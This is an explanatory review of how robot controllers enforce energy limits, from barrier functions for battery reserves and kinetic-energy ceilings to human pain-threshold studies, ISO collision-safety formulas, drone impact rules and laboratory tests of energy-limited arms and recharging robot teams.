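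Ceilings on kinetic energy have this property, but not all barrier functions do. In their paper on energy transfers, Califano and colleagues show that it still holds if the ceiling varies with position, so an arm could have a low limit near a person's seat and a higher one elsewhere. But if h is the total energy minus a constant, the rule is a floor, and the filter injects energy whenever the system falls below it. Califano and colleagues want this added energy for tasks such as walking.

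A kinetic-energy ceiling also ignores height, so the drone hovering at 30 metres satisfies it. When the drone descends at 8 metres per second, gravity supplies 157 watts, but the condition allows kinetic energy to increase by at most 16 watts, so the rotors must absorb at least 141. That takes 17.6 newtons of upward thrust, close to the drone's weight of 19.6. If the rotors cannot produce it, no permitted command exists and the theorem no longer applies. The model in the proof also leaves out outside forces such as a push.

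### A reserve is the charge left on arrival

For cases like the car two feet from a wall, Ames and colleagues describe a way to find the smaller set of states that a machine with limited actuators can stay in. The engineer chooses a fallback manoeuvre and defines h as the lowest value the original margin would reach if the machine began the manoeuvre now. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the original margin is 30 metres but h is 5 metres.

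For a battery, the natural fallback is the trip to the charger. Charge only falls along the way, so its lowest value is the charge on arrival:

h = charge now − charge needed to reach the charger

If a drone in still air draws 200 watts whether it hovers or flies, and its top speed is 10 metres per second, returning from 500 metres away takes 50 seconds and 10,000 joules, or about 2.8 watt-hours. Each metre takes 20 joules, so h = E − 20d, where E is the charge in joules and d is the distance from home in metres. If a full battery holds 50 watt-hours, a fixed reserve of 20% is 10 watt-hours, enough to fly 1.8 kilometres. A drone that turns back when its charge falls to this reserve would leave much earlier than necessary from 500 metres away, and too late to get home from 2 kilometres.

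When the drone flies outward at full speed, h falls by 400 joules per second, half from the battery's drain and half from the lengthening trip home. When it hovers, h falls by 200 joules per second. When it flies straight home at full speed, h stays constant because the charge and the energy needed for the trip fall together. With γ = 0.1 per second, the barrier condition limits the outward speed to (0.1h − 200)/20 metres per second. A drone with a margin of 4,000 joules may fly outward at 10 metres per second. With 2,000 joules it may circle the charger but not move farther away. With 1,000 joules it must approach the charger at 5 metres per second or more, and with no margin left it must fly straight home at full speed.

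When h is below zero, the condition requires a speed of more than 10 metres per second, which the drone cannot reach. A robot that exceeds its energy ceiling can brake until the rule holds again, but the drone cannot restore a broken reserve while it is in the air. A sensible designer would subtract a further allowance from h to cover errors.

### Robots that recharge themselves for months

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, developed a reserve rule for robots whose work lasts far longer than one charge. They call a task *persistified* if the robots follow the requested commands as closely as possible while every battery stays between a minimum E_min and a full level E_chg. Their barrier function is

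h = (E_chg − E)(E − E_min)

which is non-negative only between those two levels. Unlike the drone's h, it contains no term for the cost of the trip. Distance enters through a map that gives every place a value between 0 and 1, such as the strength of sunlight. The battery charges where the value is above a threshold and drains where it is below. A charging station appears on the map as a bump.

This creates a difficulty, because the motors don't change the charge directly. They change the robot's position, and the position determines how fast the battery charges or drains. The rate of change of h therefore doesn't contain the command, which leaves the filter nothing to adjust. Notomista and Egerstedt solve this with a second barrier function:

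h₂ = rate of change of h + γ₁h

As long as h₂ stays non-negative, the original h satisfies its own barrier condition. The rate of change of h₂ does contain the command, so the filter can control h₂. The robot must start with both functions non-negative. When its charge approaches the minimum, the filter steers it up the slope of the map towards a place where it can charge. The designer therefore has to make each bump wide enough that the map slopes wherever a robot may need to turn back.

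The model assumes the worst-case discharge rate, with the motors drawing full power, so the real battery should always drain more slowly than the modelled one. Robots therefore leave for the charger earlier than they need to. A second, softer goal keeps a robot at the station until its battery is nearly full, since the reserve rule alone would let it leave almost immediately and return soon after.

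### Should survival come before the task?

In his talk *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy*, Egerstedt argues that over long deployments optimality "should take a backseat to 'survivability'", meaning that keeping robots from breaking or running out of energy matters more than doing any particular task as well as possible. The optimisation therefore has survival as its constraint and closeness to the task as its objective.

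The alternative is to give the robot one score that rewards progress and penalises a low battery, but a large enough reward will outweigh almost any risk. Small risks also accumulate: a robot with a 1% chance of being stranded on each trip has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without being stranded. Notomista and Egerstedt add that strategies built around a goal are too fragile for long deployments because they depend on precise models.

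This seems right for environmental monitoring, where losing a robot ends its data collection and no single reading matters much. It is less convincing for a drone looking for a missing swimmer, because the operator may reasonably decide to sacrifice the drone. A robot can also satisfy a survival constraint simply by never leaving its charger, and only the task in the objective makes it leave.

### Checking that a way home still exists

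A formula for the energy needed to get home is hard to write when the route winds between buildings. Ames and colleagues note that an engineer can compute h by simulating the fallback, but the filter also needs the slope of h, which gets difficult to estimate numerically for machines with many state variables. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called gatekeeper that doesn't need the slope, because it only checks whether a complete plan is safe.

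At each planning step, gatekeeper builds a candidate path that follows the mission for a short while and then switches to a backup path, which must end in a region where the robot can remain safely. The robot commits to the candidate if all of it lies within the states that its sensors have so far shown to be safe. Otherwise it keeps following the path it last committed to. The proof is by induction, like the one for the diagonal robot. If the first committed path is safe, every later one is too, because the robot only replaces a safe path with another safe path.

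The energy-aware version, eware, treats a state as safe if the battery isn't empty, and requires backup paths to end in a small area around the charging station. Suppose the drone is 500 metres out with 15,000 joules and plans in steps of 10 seconds. Its first candidate path goes out to 600 metres and then home, which takes 70 seconds and 14,000 joules, so the drone commits to it. Ten seconds later it is at 600 metres with 13,000 joules. The next candidate, out to 700 metres and back, needs 16,000 joules, so the drone rejects it, follows the return leg of the first path, and lands with 1,000 joules left.

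For several drones sharing one charger, an extension called meSch first checks that their planned arrivals are far enough apart, and makes a drone return earlier if they aren't. It then checks each battery. Naveed and colleagues have also extended gatekeeper to other budgets that a robot uses up and can renew, such as position accuracy. A drone's position error grows while it estimates its movement from camera images and shrinks when it sees a known landmark, so the drone can keep some accuracy in reserve, much as it does with charge.

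### Reaching a goal by chance without running out

These guarantees cover the robot's survival but not the completion of its task. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, prove both survival and task completion for one class of models. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent chooses an action in each state, and each possible next state then follows with a known probability. The *consumption* version adds a battery with a fixed capacity. Every action uses zero or more units of energy, and certain reload states fill the battery completely and at once.

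Their theorem covers an agent that must visit a target again and again. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some strategy achieves this with probability 1 without the charge ever falling below zero, and can construct the strategy if it exists. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to targets that the agent needs to reach only once.

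Suppose a drone with a capacity of 12 units has to photograph a mast that cloud hides half the time:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (reload) | Fly out | 2 | Junction |
| Junction | Go home | 2 | Base |
| Junction | Try the mast | 4 | Mast or cloud, with equal chances |
| Cloud | Turn back | 1 | Junction |
| Mast | Go home | 3 | Base |

The algorithm first finds, for each state, the smallest charge that guarantees the drone can reach a charger. For each action, it adds the energy used to the highest requirement among the possible next states, then chooses the action with the lowest total. It repeats this until the requirements stop changing. Here the drone needs 2 units at the junction, 3 in the cloud and 3 at the mast.

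Next, the algorithm finds the smallest charge that gives the drone some chance of reaching the target while still leaving enough to get back after every unlucky outcome. Trying the mast uses 4 units, and the drone needs 3 afterwards in either case, so the resulting strategy is to try the mast if it has at least 7 units at the junction and otherwise go home.

The drone leaves the base with 12 units and reaches the junction with 10. If it meets cloud, it gets back to the junction with 5. A second attempt from there would leave it with 1, too little to get home from the mast or the cloud, so it returns to base and recharges. Each trip succeeds half the time, and the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. Since the drone can always start again, it eventually reaches the mast with probability 1. A capacity of 9 would be just enough for this strategy. With 8, the drone would arrive at the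 junction with 6, and no safe strategy could reach the mast.

The drone's survival doesn't depend on the probabilities, because the calculation covers every possible outcome. If cloud hid the mast nine times out of ten, the same strategy would still succeed with probability 1, but it would need ten trips on average instead of two. If the mast were always hidden, the drone would fly back and forth forever without succeeding, but it would never run out of energy. However, using an extra unit of energy on some leg of the trip could strand it.

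### Why full reloads make the problem easier

The simplest method would copy every state once for each possible charge. A capacity of a million takes only about 20 binary digits to write down but would require a million copies of each state, so the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Blahoudek and colleagues avoid the copies because a strategy needs only a few charge thresholds for each state, like the 7 at the junction. These are enough because a full reload makes the earlier charge irrelevant, and between reloads the charge can only fall or stay level, so the system can't build up a reserve gradually.

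In the more general *energy* models, any action can add or remove any whole number of units. A robot might gain one unit on each lap of a sunny loop and need a million laps to store enough energy for one crossing. Deciding whether a player can keep the charge non-negative against an opponent is then at least as hard as solving a *mean-payoff game*. In such a game, two players move along the edges of a graph, each labelled with a number, and one tries to lower the long-run average per step while the other tries to raise it. The two problems are related because repeating a loop that loses energy on average eventually drains even the largest battery. Blahoudek and colleagues add that the difficulty remains when chance replaces the opponent.

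In 2020, some researchers thought a polynomial-time method for energy models would require a theoretical breakthrough. There has been progress since then. Dorfman and Zwick's *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games was known as of October 2026, but that there was a quasipolynomial one from OpenAI, meaning its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) provides another quasipolynomial route, and notes that energy games with a single resource are equivalent to mean-payoff games up to polynomial factors. A polynomial-time method may yet come from linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) explains that a combinatorial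 algorithm for linear programming would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were also strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

The consumption model works well for a drone that swaps its battery at a base, but poorly for a solar-powered robot, because the robot gains charge in small amounts as it moves around.

### What each theorem assumes

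| Guarantee | Motion | Actuators | Consumption | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic-energy filter | Inertia and weight are correct, and nothing outside pushes the robot | Can brake as hard as the condition requires | Not needed | Not needed |
| Persistified task | The equations of motion are correct | Can climb the charging map as fast as the condition requires | Never above the modelled worst case | The map shows where charging works |
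| Return-plan check | The robot follows its committed path | Can fly the backup path | Never above the planned amount | Available and working on arrival |
| Consumption model | The model lists every possible outcome | Can carry out every listed action | Never above the listed cost | Fills the battery on every visit |

The assumption about actuators is easy to overlook. The optimisation that Notomista and Egerstedt solve puts no limit on the commands, so it may command a speed that the wheels cannot reach. Two rules can also conflict even when the system can satisfy each one alone. An 80-joule ceiling limits the 2-kilogram drone to about 8.9 metres per second, and at that speed the 500-metre return uses about 11,200 joules. A reserve calculated for a return at 10 metres per second would be about 1,200 joules too small. The drone would then have to break the ceiling or fail to get home, although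 an engineer had proved each rule separately.

A worst-case figure for consumption is valid only for the cases it covers. Full motor power is a sound upper limit on how fast the battery drains, but not on how much energy the trip uses, because a headwind lengthens the trip.

Of the assumptions in these proofs, the robot has least control over whether a charger is available. The drone that lands with 1,000 joules left could have hovered for only five more seconds, so a blocked landing pad would have brought it down. meSch spaces out arrivals so that one drone doesn't block another, but this doesn't help if the station has lost power. A designer could guard against the failure of one station by requiring enough charge to reach a second, but this would shorten missions.

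## Measurements on people and the energy limits drawn from them

A robot's energy limit has to come from measurements on human bodies, because a proof that the robot stays below the limit doesn't show what the limit should be. For robots that work beside people, much of the evidence comes from volunteers who pressed a button when a probe began to hurt. Converting their responses into a limit in joules takes several steps of calculation, and each step adds an assumption.

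### Pain onset in 100 volunteers

In *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues describe the University of Mainz study behind many of today's limits. The 100 volunteers were aged 18 to 66, and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres, against 29 sites on the body. At most sites the force rose by 5 newtons per second. The volunteers pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the probe withdrew.

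Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth of people felt pain at 9 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the same range ran from 35 to 102. A limit set at the median would therefore allow forces that hurt half the people it is meant to protect. Muttray and colleagues left the choice of limits to the international standards committee.

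The researchers made 12,047 measurements and found 16 small bruises in 10 people, all after repeated presses at the same site. They conclude that pain onset is a safe limit for clamping forces in healthy people. This seems well supported for slow pressure from a blunt object, but the study did not include ill people, and some people who were afraid of pain declined to take part. It also did not test the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts.

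Most of the force passed through the corners and edges of the probe, and some volunteers could point to the spot where the pressure peaked. The pressure sensors did not reach the corners, so Muttray and colleagues extrapolated the peaks there. Even so, some companies rounded off the edges of their robots' tools because of the interim results.

### From slow pressure to sudden impact

At 5 newtons per second, the force takes almost 12 seconds to reach the median threshold for the finger, but a collision lasts a fraction of a second. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people, accounts for this difference by doubling the slow-contact limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The energy stored in a spring grows with the square of the force, so doubling the force limit allows four times the energy.

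Zanella and colleagues consider the doubling consistent with earlier experiments, but *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of the limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. The sources of the limits include the Mainz measurements and an older set of German recommendations that Muttray and colleagues describe as based on a literature search.

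Several groups have since tested impacts directly. In a study for DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, researchers swung a pendulum at volunteers and raised the energy until the volunteers felt slight pain. Combined with earlier data, the results gave limits for 21 body parts. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measured collision pain at 15 sites in 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later trial with 37 people, found that its results and those of existing studies varied considerably because each study had used different contact conditions. The direct tests have not yet produced one agreed set of numbers.

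Pain onset is also a cautious limit. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the thresholds at which 40 men first felt pain and at which they could bear no more, again under slow contact, but neither is an injury threshold.

Much of the older injury research, which drew on cadavers, dummies and accident records, already used energy. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers loaded pieces of skull until they broke and calculated the energy absorbed before breaking. This energy varied less with loading speed than peak force did, which supports using energy as a measure of fracture. Other researchers estimated the energy needed to tear parts of the neck, or related the risk of concussion to the power of a blow to the head. These data can be used to estimate roughly where catastrophic injury begins, but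 not to predict whether a robot's touch will leave a bruise, because dead tissue doesn't bruise as living tissue does and dummies don't bruise at all.

### Two masses and a spring

A controller cannot limit pain directly, so the specification converts a force limit into a speed limit. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations, adopted the contact limits unchanged. They are in Annex M, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists as informative, meaning it gives guidance, not requirements. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, with its tools and workpieces, can qualify as collaborative.

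The model treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block has the robot's *effective mass* m_R, which is its apparent mass at the point and in the direction of contact. The other has the effective mass m_H of the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue. Before impact, the robot moves at speed v₀ and the body part is at rest.

1. As long as nothing outside pushes on the pair, their total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same.
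2. The spring compresses until both blocks move at the same speed v, so m_R·v₀ = (m_R + m_H)·v.
3. At that moment the blocks have less kinetic energy than the robot had before impact. The difference is in the spring:

   energy in the tissue = ½ × [m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)] × v₀²

4. A spring that pushes with force F holds F²/2k. Setting F to the highest tolerable force F_max gives the highest permissible speed:

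   v_max = F_max × √[(m_R + m_H) / (k·m_R·m_H)]

A robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms moving at 1 metre per second carries 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a free body part of 1 kilogram, the two reach a common speed of 0.75 metres per second. They still have 1.125 joules of kinetic energy, so 0.375 joules goes into the tissue. If the body part is clamped against a wall, the robot has to stop, and all 1.5 joules goes into the tissue. Clamping multiplies the energy absorbed by the tissue by four and the peak force by two. With a tissue stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, for example, the peak force rises from 150 to 300 newtons.

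The standard's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the lost kinetic energy goes into deforming or breaking tissue. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the load on the tissue peaks when the spring is shortest. Whether the bodies then bounce apart or stay together does not affect that peak.

More seriously, the model leaves out the motors. A robot can arrive slowly and still crush a hand against a table if its controller keeps pushing. Lachner and colleagues therefore limit both the kinetic energy exchanged in a collision and the potential energy of the controller's virtual spring during clamping. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, also limit both, and calculate the permissible energy as F²/2k. They point out that an automatic stop may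 not help someone pinned to a wall, because the person may be unable to escape.

### How heavy is a forearm?

The effective mass of a body part depends on what moves with it. A typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO/TS 15066 assigns it an effective mass of 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves too. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kilograms but is assigned 75 kilograms, roughly the mass of a whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

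The specification takes the robot's effective mass to be the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, ignoring the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Both matter, as they do when someone pushes a door. A uniform 30-kilogram door feels like 10 kilograms to someone pushing its outer edge and 40 to someone pushing halfway to the hinge. Someone pushing straight towards the hinge can hardly move it at all.

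Engineers can calculate the same quantity for an arm:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, M is the matrix that describes the inertia of the joints, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. If the specification's constant is larger than the formula's value, the robot moves more slowly than it needs to, and if it is smaller, the calculated speed limit is too high. The formula is accurate only if the robot model is, and an unregistered tool or workpiece makes the model's M wrong.

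### Speed limits for one robot arm

Zanella and colleagues calculated how these choices affect the speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, without a tool. Their most permissive case assumes that the person can recoil, that the body part the robot might hit is known, and that the robot recalculates its effective mass for each pose and direction. They averaged the speed limits over a grid of hand positions with 20 directions at each. The other columns in the table give the speed allowed under simpler assumptions as a share of the speed in the most permissive case.

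| Body region | Most permissive limit (m/s) | Constant robot mass | Clamping possible | Both | Both, body part unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.217 | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |
| Neck | 1.615 | 84% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.546 | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.687 | 78% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.209 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Thighs and knees | 1.536 | 56% | 49% | 27% | 7% |
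| Lower legs | 0.828 | 56% | 49% | 27% | 12% |

A robot that does not know which body part it might hit has to assume the face. If clamping is also possible, its speed limit falls to about 0.10 metres per second. The most permissive limit is 15 times higher for the chest and more than 20 times higher for the hands. Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot that can recognise a free arm or torso could safely move more than ten times as fast as one designed for the worst case.

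That gap is the gain from perfect perception, which no robot has. The speed limit for the neck is over seven times the limit for the face, though they are only a few centimetres apart. A robot that moved at the neck's limit and hit a chin would carry about 55 times the energy permitted there. The baseline is also an average over poses, so some poses and directions need a lower limit. The tenfold figure is best read as an upper estimate of the gain from better sensing, and a factory that cannot verify its sensors has good reason to give up the extra speed.

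The review's other main finding is that the standard may understate the risk when a person is clamped. For a contact that may trap someone, ISO/TS 15066 uses the lower force limit for slow contact but keeps the formula for a body part that can recoil. The hand's effective mass is 0.6 kilograms and the Panda's, by the specification's rule, is 5.545 kilograms. With these masses, the formula counts only about a tenth of the robot's energy as entering the hand, although all of it does if the hand cannot move.

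With these figures, the formula would allow a robot to move at about 1 metre per second towards a hand that might be trapped, while the clamped model allows about 0.3. For a thigh, the two speeds differ by less than 4%, because the specification already treats the leg as almost immovable. The problem is worst for the neck, arms and hands. Nobody has tested this by striking a person, but the argument relies only on conservation of momentum and the standard's own masses, so the standard is very likely wrong about a trapped hand. Some published controllers already avoid the error by keeping the robot's total kinetic energy below what the tissue can store. Zanella and colleagues find this limit too restrictive as a general rule and would apply it only where clamping is possible.

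### The same energy from an edge and a wedge

So far the calculation has treated every contact as blunt. By Zanella and colleagues' figures, the needle produces a pressure of more than 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, and the foam ball produces less than 50.

Kirschner, Huber and colleagues tested how much shape matters for objects a factory robot might carry (*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, 2026). They tied pigs' feet to a pendulum that stood in for a human arm and swung a second pendulum into them at 1 to 2 metres per second. The second pendulum represented a robot with an effective mass of about 1.4 to 9.5 kilograms. It carried an aluminium wedge, an unfinished edge or a sheet 1.6 millimetres thick, and struck at an angle so that it slid along the skin.

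In 1,080 such collisions, the wedge caused no cuts or abrasions up to 2.68 joules, the sheet none up to 1.10 and the edge none up to 0.78. A single limit for all three would therefore be either dangerous for the edge or more than three times stricter than the wedge requires. The real threshold for the edge may be lower than 0.78 joules, because the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed already carried about 0.7 joules and a few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings. In an earlier experiment with head-on impacts, injuries began at less than half the energy.

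Injuries were worse on average at higher energies, but the energy ranges for different injury levels overlapped widely. In the steeper of the two sliding tests, the median energy was 4.71 joules in collisions without injury and 7.81 joules in those that caused minor injury. A quarter of the collisions without injury exceeded 8.63 joules. Energy is therefore useful for predicting injury across many collisions but predicts the outcome of a single collision poorly. Force was no better a predictor, since Kirschner and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in their force readings, possibly because the contacts were so short.

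Tests on thawed pigs' feet cannot measure pain, and pig skin is tougher than human skin in places. Kirschner and colleagues expect human thresholds to be no higher, so their measurements indicate danger but don't establish safe limits. Under the current standard, with the constant robot mass, the Panda's speed limit for a free hand is about 2 metres per second. This corresponds to 11 joules of kinetic energy, 14 times the level at which the edge began to cut. The standard's data come from blunt contacts, so this doesn't contradict them, but a robot that picks up a piece of sheet metal becomes much more dangerous at the same kinetic energy.

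One remedy is to divide the energy by the area of contact. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact with moving machine parts, proposes two limits. The limit is 0.18 joules per square centimetre for impacts that may happen any number of times, and 1.0 joule per square centimetre for impacts that may leave a bruise and happen to one person at most once a day. The draft excludes sharp edges and contact above the shoulders. ISO has referred it back to the committee.

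How the energy limit should grow with contact area is not settled. In Zanella and colleagues' version of the spring model, doubling the area doubles the tolerable force and hence the speed, which quadruples the permissible energy. The draft would only double it. The results differ because Zanella and colleagues hold the stiffness constant. If a larger contact compresses more tissue and the stiffness grows in proportion to the area, the spring model also doubles the energy. The draft's rule is more cautious for contacts larger than the one tested. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, have begun to measure how contact size affects pain in the skin and in deeper tissue, to build a test dummy that reacts to painful loads. Their results could also inform the successor to ISO/TS 15066, which DIN's *Collaborative Safety*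 lists as a project begun in June 2025.

Power also matters, but a power valve does little to limit it in a collision. In the worked example with the free body part, the tissue reaches its peak load after about 8 milliseconds. A 10-watt valve would let through 0.08 joules in that time, while the robot's motion delivers 0.375 joules. Padding helps more, because a softer contact spreads the same energy over a longer time and lowers the peak force.

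The argument for limiting energy is strongest for a blunt machine of known shape, where one limit covers many poses and speeds. For a machine with a sharp edge, the designer must either set a separate energy limit for each tool or keep the edge away from people.

### Legal limits for drones

Aviation regulators set legal limits on impact energy that are far higher than those for robot arms. European rules limit class C1 drones to 80 joules. The US Federal Aviation Administration set lower limits in the rules for flight over people that it adopted in 2021, and states them in foot-pounds (about 1.36 joules each).

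| Rule | Energy | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| EU class C1 | 80 J | Energy transmitted to a human head at terminal velocity |
| US Category 2 | 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | Injury less severe than a rigid object would cause by transferring this energy |
| US Category 3 | 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | The same test, with tighter restrictions on flight over people |

The 2-kilogram drone that reaches 80 joules at 8.9 metres per second would reach the two US figures at 3.9 and 5.8 metres per second, if all its kinetic energy went into the person. Without air drag, it would reach 3.9 metres per second after falling about 0.8 metres, 5.8 after about 1.7 metres, and 8.9 after about 4.1 metres.

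The US wording deals better with the needle and the foam ball because it compares injuries and uses energy only to define the benchmark. A soft drone may therefore carry more than 15 joules if it does less harm than the rigid object would. Categories 1 to 3 also prohibit exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. However, a manufacturer has to show how severe an injury would be, which is harder than weighing a drone and calculating its speed.

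Both systems also allow light drones on weight alone, which greatly weakens the energy limits. A European C1 drone just under the 900-gram threshold carries almost 146 joules at 18 metres per second. US Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds, or about 250 grams, with no energy test. At 19 metres per second, a drone of that weight carries 45 joules, more than the Category 3 limit. Light drones may well transfer a smaller share of their energy, but the weight rules don't require anyone to show it.

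The limits for drones and robot arms differ so much because a worker may brush against a robot every day, while a drone should almost never hit anyone. The robot limits are therefore meant to prevent even the start of pain, whereas the US drone rule explicitly permits some injury. At its worst-case limit of 0.10 metres per second, the Panda arm carries about 0.03 joules, less than a two-thousandth of the European drone limit of 80 joules. Applying that drone limit to the Panda would allow it to strike a worker's face at more than 5 metres per second.

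## Robot tests under the conditions the designers expected

A limit on energy or battery charge is useful only if a real machine can stay within it despite noisy sensors, friction in its joints and limited time to compute each command. Researchers have tested maximum energy limits on robot arms and minimum battery reserves on small teams of ground robots and drones, mostly in laboratories where the task, the machine and its energy use matched the model. The robots stayed within their limits in these tests, but several of the tests used a simulated battery.

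### Arms with an energy budget

Lachner and colleagues tested their energy budget on an arm under impedance control. On contact, the arm gave way instead of continuing to press, which removed the danger of clamping someone. It then returned to its planned path by itself. Saqib and colleagues explain that this controller lowers its stiffness when the total energy exceeds the budget, and raises it to oppose outside pushes that give the arm too much kinetic energy. They object that the controller reacts only after the arm has exceeded the budget and has no explicit stability proof. If they are right, the argument for this controller depends more on experiments than the argument for a barrier function does.

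Their own controller softens the arm before it reaches the limit. It adapts a familiar design, the proportional-derivative controller, which gives each joint its own virtual spring and damper. The controller multiplies the ordinary stiffness by a factor r that depends on the arm's energy E:

r = 1 / (1 + (E/β)^α)

Here β is the energy at which r falls to one half, and α sets how sharply it falls. In simulation, Saqib and colleagues used a limit of 1.5 joules with β = 1 joule and α = 10, so r is 99.9% at 0.5 joules, 50% at 1 joule and less than 2% at 1.5 joules. As r falls, a small residual stiffness takes over. The controller calculates this stiffness by dividing the energy limit equally among the joints and reducing each joint's share as it moves away from its target. When r is close to zero, the virtual springs together hold less than half the limit, however far the joints are from their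 targets. A separate term adds damping when the arm's kinetic energy is high. Saqib and colleagues preferred to resist a push with damping rather than extra stiffness, because a stiffened spring would push back at the person.

They tested the adaptive controller on the seven-joint right arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot, and compared it to an ordinary controller with fixed settings. When the simulated arm followed a slow, smooth path, its energy stayed far below the limit and the two controllers performed almost identically. In the other tests, only the ordinary controller exceeded the limit. Settling time is how long the joints took to come within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of their targets. In the push tests, it is counted from the release.

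| Test | Limit (J) | Largest deflection, ordinary / adaptive (rad) | Settling time, ordinary / adaptive (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden new target, simulated | 1.5 | – | 2.09 / 3.21 |
| Push on the forearm, simulated | 1.5 | 0.375 / 0.997 | 1.19 / 3.73 |
| Push at the shoulder, real arm | 0.15 | 0.185 / 0.47 | 1.52 / 4.30 |

The sudden new target was a severe test because, at the ordinary stiffness of 10 newton-metres per radian, it loads the virtual springs with about 14 joules at once, more than nine times the limit.

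The test on the real arm was much milder. The ordinary controller peaked at 0.17 joules against a limit of 0.15, and the excess would lift a 100-gram apple about two centimetres. A person applied the push by hand, so the force may have differed between the two runs. The energy figures come from the joint sensors and a model of the arm's inertia, so an error in the model would affect both the controller and the measurement of its success.

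The settings were less strict on the real arm too. With β = 0.13 joules and α = 3, r is still 39% at the limit, so the arm keeps a good part of its stiffness there. Saqib and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough push can overcome the added damping and break the limit.

Saqib and colleagues also had to depart from their own proof. The proof requires that stiffness rise only as fast as damping removes energy, but damping removes no energy when the arm is still, so an arm that had softened and stopped could never stiffen again. They therefore let the stiffness rise in small steps, citing earlier work in which a controller briefly broke a similar condition with no observed instability.

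In the hardware test, the adaptive arm gave way about two and a half times as far and took almost three times as long to return. This is probably a small drawback for an arm that people seldom touch, since the controllers barely differ at low energy. The comparison leaves out a simpler alternative, an ordinary controller with permanently lower stiffness, which would also have stored less energy for a given deflection but would have tracked more loosely all the time.

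### Ground robots that recharge themselves

The Robotarium is a laboratory where researchers can run teams of small wheeled robots remotely. Ames and colleagues used it to test a reserve floor on six robots that had to monitor a rectangular area for longer than one battery charge would last. Each robot also had to avoid overcharging and collisions, including with two more robots that drove around as obstacles. The controller combined these rules into one barrier function, equal to the smallest margin among them. When the robots could not satisfy everything at once, the controller could relax only the monitoring task.

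The robots and their movements were real, but their batteries were simulated, and a projector displayed the six charging stations on the floor. The robots left to recharge, returned to work and kept the area covered. There were as many stations as robots, so no robot had to wait for one.

Notomista and Egerstedt ran a similar trial with real batteries. Seven robots covered an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one edge, and their measured charge stayed between the minimum and full levels. Each robot covered the part of the floor nearest to it and moved towards the centre of that part. The coverage score was the sum of the squared distances from every point to its nearest robot, so a lower score was better. The score fell when all the robots were free to work and rose when some had to charge, whereas robots with unlimited energy would have settled into good positions and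 stayed there.

They had also checked their battery model against a 24-hour record from a solar-powered robot, and the model reproduced the general shape of the charging and discharging curves. The trial is therefore better evidence about batteries than the one with projected chargers, although it is still a single demonstration.

In a separate simulation, one robot explored an area while sunlight moved across it. Notomista and Egerstedt compared their full controller with a version that lacked the goal of charging until nearly full. The reduced version returned to charge more often and departed further from its task over the run. This result supports including the charging goal, but it doesn't show that the barrier function is better than a fixed low-battery threshold.

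Neither Robotarium trial included a fixed battery threshold for comparison, and the testbed may be too small for a useful one. No two points in the larger trial's area were more than 5.7 metres apart, so the charge needed to reach a charger varied little. A rule that sent every robot back at, say, 20% charge might have worked almost as well. Calculating the charge needed for each trip should help more outdoors, where distances vary more.

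### Drones that share one charger

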